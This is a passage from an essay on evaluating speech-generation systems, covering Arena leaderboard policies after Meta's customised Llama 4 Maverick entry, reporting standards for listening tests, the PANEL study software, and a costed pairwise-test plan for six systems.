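Arena has good reason to ask for that confirmation. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had customised to appeal to voters. Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made this clearer, and it added the publicly available version to the site. Under its present policy, Arena removes a model from the leaderboard if the released version differs from the one tested.

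Arena now lists all retired models publicly, as Singh and colleagues had asked. It also says that public models typically have an equal chance of appearing in a battle, with adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". The April version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) cited more frequent appearances for new and leading models as an example. The later text omits this example, so readers know less about the adjustments.

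Arena has not adopted the two changes that Singh and colleagues considered most urgent: publishing every variant's score and capping the number of variants, for instance at three at a time. Publishing every score might discourage companies from trying risky ideas, and it isn't needed to remove the luck if Arena counts only fresh votes. But counting only fresh votes doesn't remove the advantage a company gains by collecting more prompts or tuning a model to the arena's voters. Arena could at least print the number of private variants beside each score, which would take almost no effort.

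*Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualised revenue and that its customers include companies that Arena ranks. This doesn't show that Arena favours them, but the financial interest makes precise public rules more important.

Organised groups of voters can also change a ranking. The main defence is to remove votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns, as Arena has done since September 2025.

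The owner of the invented arena could require each company to name one dated version and one voice by a deadline, state how many variants it has tried on the site, and agree not to withdraw the result. Companies could still run private trials beforehand, but only with different sentences and listeners, and votes from those trials wouldn't count.

### What to report

The ITU wants a MUSHRA report to contain enough detail for a knowledgeable person to repeat the test. Modrzejewski and colleagues propose a minimum list of nine items to report for listening tests of generated music. The two lists overlap, but each has useful details the other lacks.

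| Part of the report | For a MUSHRA test | For generated music |
|---|---|---|
| Material | How experts chose the excerpts | How researchers chose the prompts, how many outputs each system produced per prompt, and whether anyone picked among them |
| Listeners | Number, experience, and the rules for excluding people afterwards | Number, recruitment, musical training, and whether any of them is an author |
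| Procedure | Design, training, instructions and running order | Random order for each listener, several items per system, and several listeners per item |
| Playback | Room, equipment, and any departure from the required acoustics | Device, loudness matching, sample rate, length, and whether the excerpts come from longer outputs |
| Comparison points | Anchors, with code for making any unusual ones | None required |
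| Results | Median and spread of the middle half of the scores, graphs, and significant differences | Interval for the difference between systems, allowing for listeners and items, and any correction for the number of comparisons |

Modrzejewski and colleagues also cover a problem that codec engineers rarely have. If a developer trained a system to score well with an automatic judge, the judge's score measures how well that training worked, so the report needs a human test on the same items.

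The ITU recommends plotting the raw scores before averaging them and, if they form two clusters, analysing each cluster separately. To help detect clusters, it provides a coefficient between 0 and 1, with values above 5/9 suggesting more than one cluster. In a test of voices, two clusters may well reflect two camps of listeners like those described earlier.

An arena should also report how often each model appeared, when it joined and left, how many private variants preceded it, and which votes the operator removed. Neither list includes these items because both lists were written for tests that have a beginning and an end.

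### Software for running a study

A laboratory can now follow such a plan without writing its own website. *PANEL* (Spanio, Poltronieri and Rocamora, 2026) describes a free, open-source program that a laboratory installs on its own server. Researchers build the study in a browser and send participants a link. The study can use sound, video, images or text, and participants either rate one sample at a time or compare two outputs for the same prompt. PANEL then calculates win rates and Bradley–Terry scores.

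PANEL lets researchers run a pilot and keeps its answers separate from the final data. Once the real study starts, nobody can change its structure. The program flags participants who finish implausibly fast, give the same rating throughout or seem to have taken part twice, and it records how long each person played a clip. It can also estimate the necessary sample size. Researchers can export the whole study, including the questions, samples and consent text, so that others can inspect exactly what participants saw.

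Spanio and colleagues built PANEL because arenas rank public systems and can't help a laboratory compare two unfinished versions of its own model. Older programs such as webMUSHRA provide a good listening interface but offer less help with screening, statistics and personal data. Neither of PANEL's two modes provides a MUSHRA interface, so a laboratory that wants one would still need the older software.

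PANEL updates the results continuously, which could tempt a researcher to stop the test as soon as a favourite is ahead. The paper describes the program's design and doesn't compare the quality of its data with that of other methods.

### A plan for the six systems

Pairs are a better choice than MUSHRA for the invented arena's controlled test of systems A to F, because Modrzejewski and colleagues recommend preference tests when the outputs have no common reference. Each pair needs 784 votes to detect a 55% win rate with 80% power, so the 15 pairs need 11,760. If the arena's owner reserves 20% of the trials for anchors and identical pairs, the total is 14,700 trials, or 30 each for 490 listeners.

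| Part of the plan | Decision |
|---|---|
| Question | "Which voice would you rather have read you a novel?" |
| Entrants | A to F, with one dated version and one voice each; no changes or withdrawals after the deadline |
| Sentences | 784 unpublished sentences from fiction, up to 12 seconds each, chosen by a few people who have heard all six systems |
| Clips | The first output for each sentence, 4,704 in all, matched for loudness |
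| Listeners | 490 regular audiobook listeners who speak fluent English |
| Each session | 24 comparisons between systems, two identical pairs, two with a human reading, one with an old synthesizer, and one with a clip that stops halfway |
| Vote | A or B after hearing both clips in full, then "Could you hear a difference?" |
| Exclusions | Only people who fail the entry checks or show clear signs of fraud |
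| End of the test | After the planned number of listeners, with no earlier look at the results |
| Main result | The win rate in all 15 pairs, with intervals that allow for repeated votes by one person |

Every sentence appears once in each of the 15 pairs, and a different listener hears it each time, so no sentence can dominate the result for a pair. One unlucky reading affects only five votes. The owner needs human readings for perhaps 100 of the sentences. With the 980 votes on these, the owner could estimate each system's win rate against a person to within about 8 percentage points. The clip that stops halfway helps the owner estimate how many votes are guesses.

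Each person hears a given pair only once or twice. If two votes by the same person on one pair have a correlation of 0.1, as in the earlier example, the owner needs about 7% more votes.

The simplest correction for 15 comparisons divides the 5% significance level by 15, which raises the requirement from 784 votes per pair to 1,426. Hochberg's method is less strict, so 1,426 is a cautious figure.

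| Version of the plan | Votes per pair | All trials | Listeners | Listeners' pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 784 | 14,700 | 490 | £2,450 |
| Allowing for repeated votes | 843 | 15,800 | 527 | £2,650 |
| Also correcting for 15 comparisons | 1,533 | 28,750 | 959 | £4,800 |

The last column assumes that a session takes 25 minutes and that listeners earn £12 an hour, so each receives £5. Pay varies by country and recruitment site, and the sites add their own fees. Hosting is cheap by comparison. Pavlovia, a paid service for online experiments, charges £0.24 per participant according to Spanio and colleagues, or £118 for 490 people and £230 for 959. With PANEL, the owner pays only for a server. The owner also has to pay for the narrators, the people who choose the sentences, and the synthesis of the clips. If about 18% of applicants fail the entry checks, as in the English P.808 test described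 earlier, the basic plan needs nearly 600 applicants.

The owner could save most of this by fitting one Bradley–Terry ranking to all the votes, which would cut the basic plan to about 164 listeners. But the result would depend on the assumption that each system has a single strength, and on listeners whose votes on the same system tend to agree. For a first test, I would collect the direct votes, because the owner can also use them to check whether that assumption holds.

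### Repeating the test beside the open vote

The controlled test can run perhaps every six months, while the open vote continues. On an announced date, the owner takes the top six publicly available systems from the open ranking and invites their makers to enter. A system that joins later has only its open score until the next round.

Later rounds needn't cover all 15 pairs. The open vote shows which systems are far apart, so the owner can test only the five pairs of neighbours in the ranking. Since the controlled test uses only fresh votes, choosing the pairs this way doesn't bias its results. In a sixth comparison, new listeners should judge the saved clips of B and C from the first round, to check whether tastes have changed. With corrections for six comparisons and for repeated votes, such a round needs about 400 listeners, or £2,000 in pay.

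The controlled test's results belong in a separate, dated column next to the open score. Suppose the open vote puts C ahead of D, but D wins 56% of the controlled votes. The owner can then run the controlled sentences in the open arena for a few weeks. If D wins there too, the visitors' sentences had favoured C. If C still wins, the difference more likely comes from the voters or how they listen.
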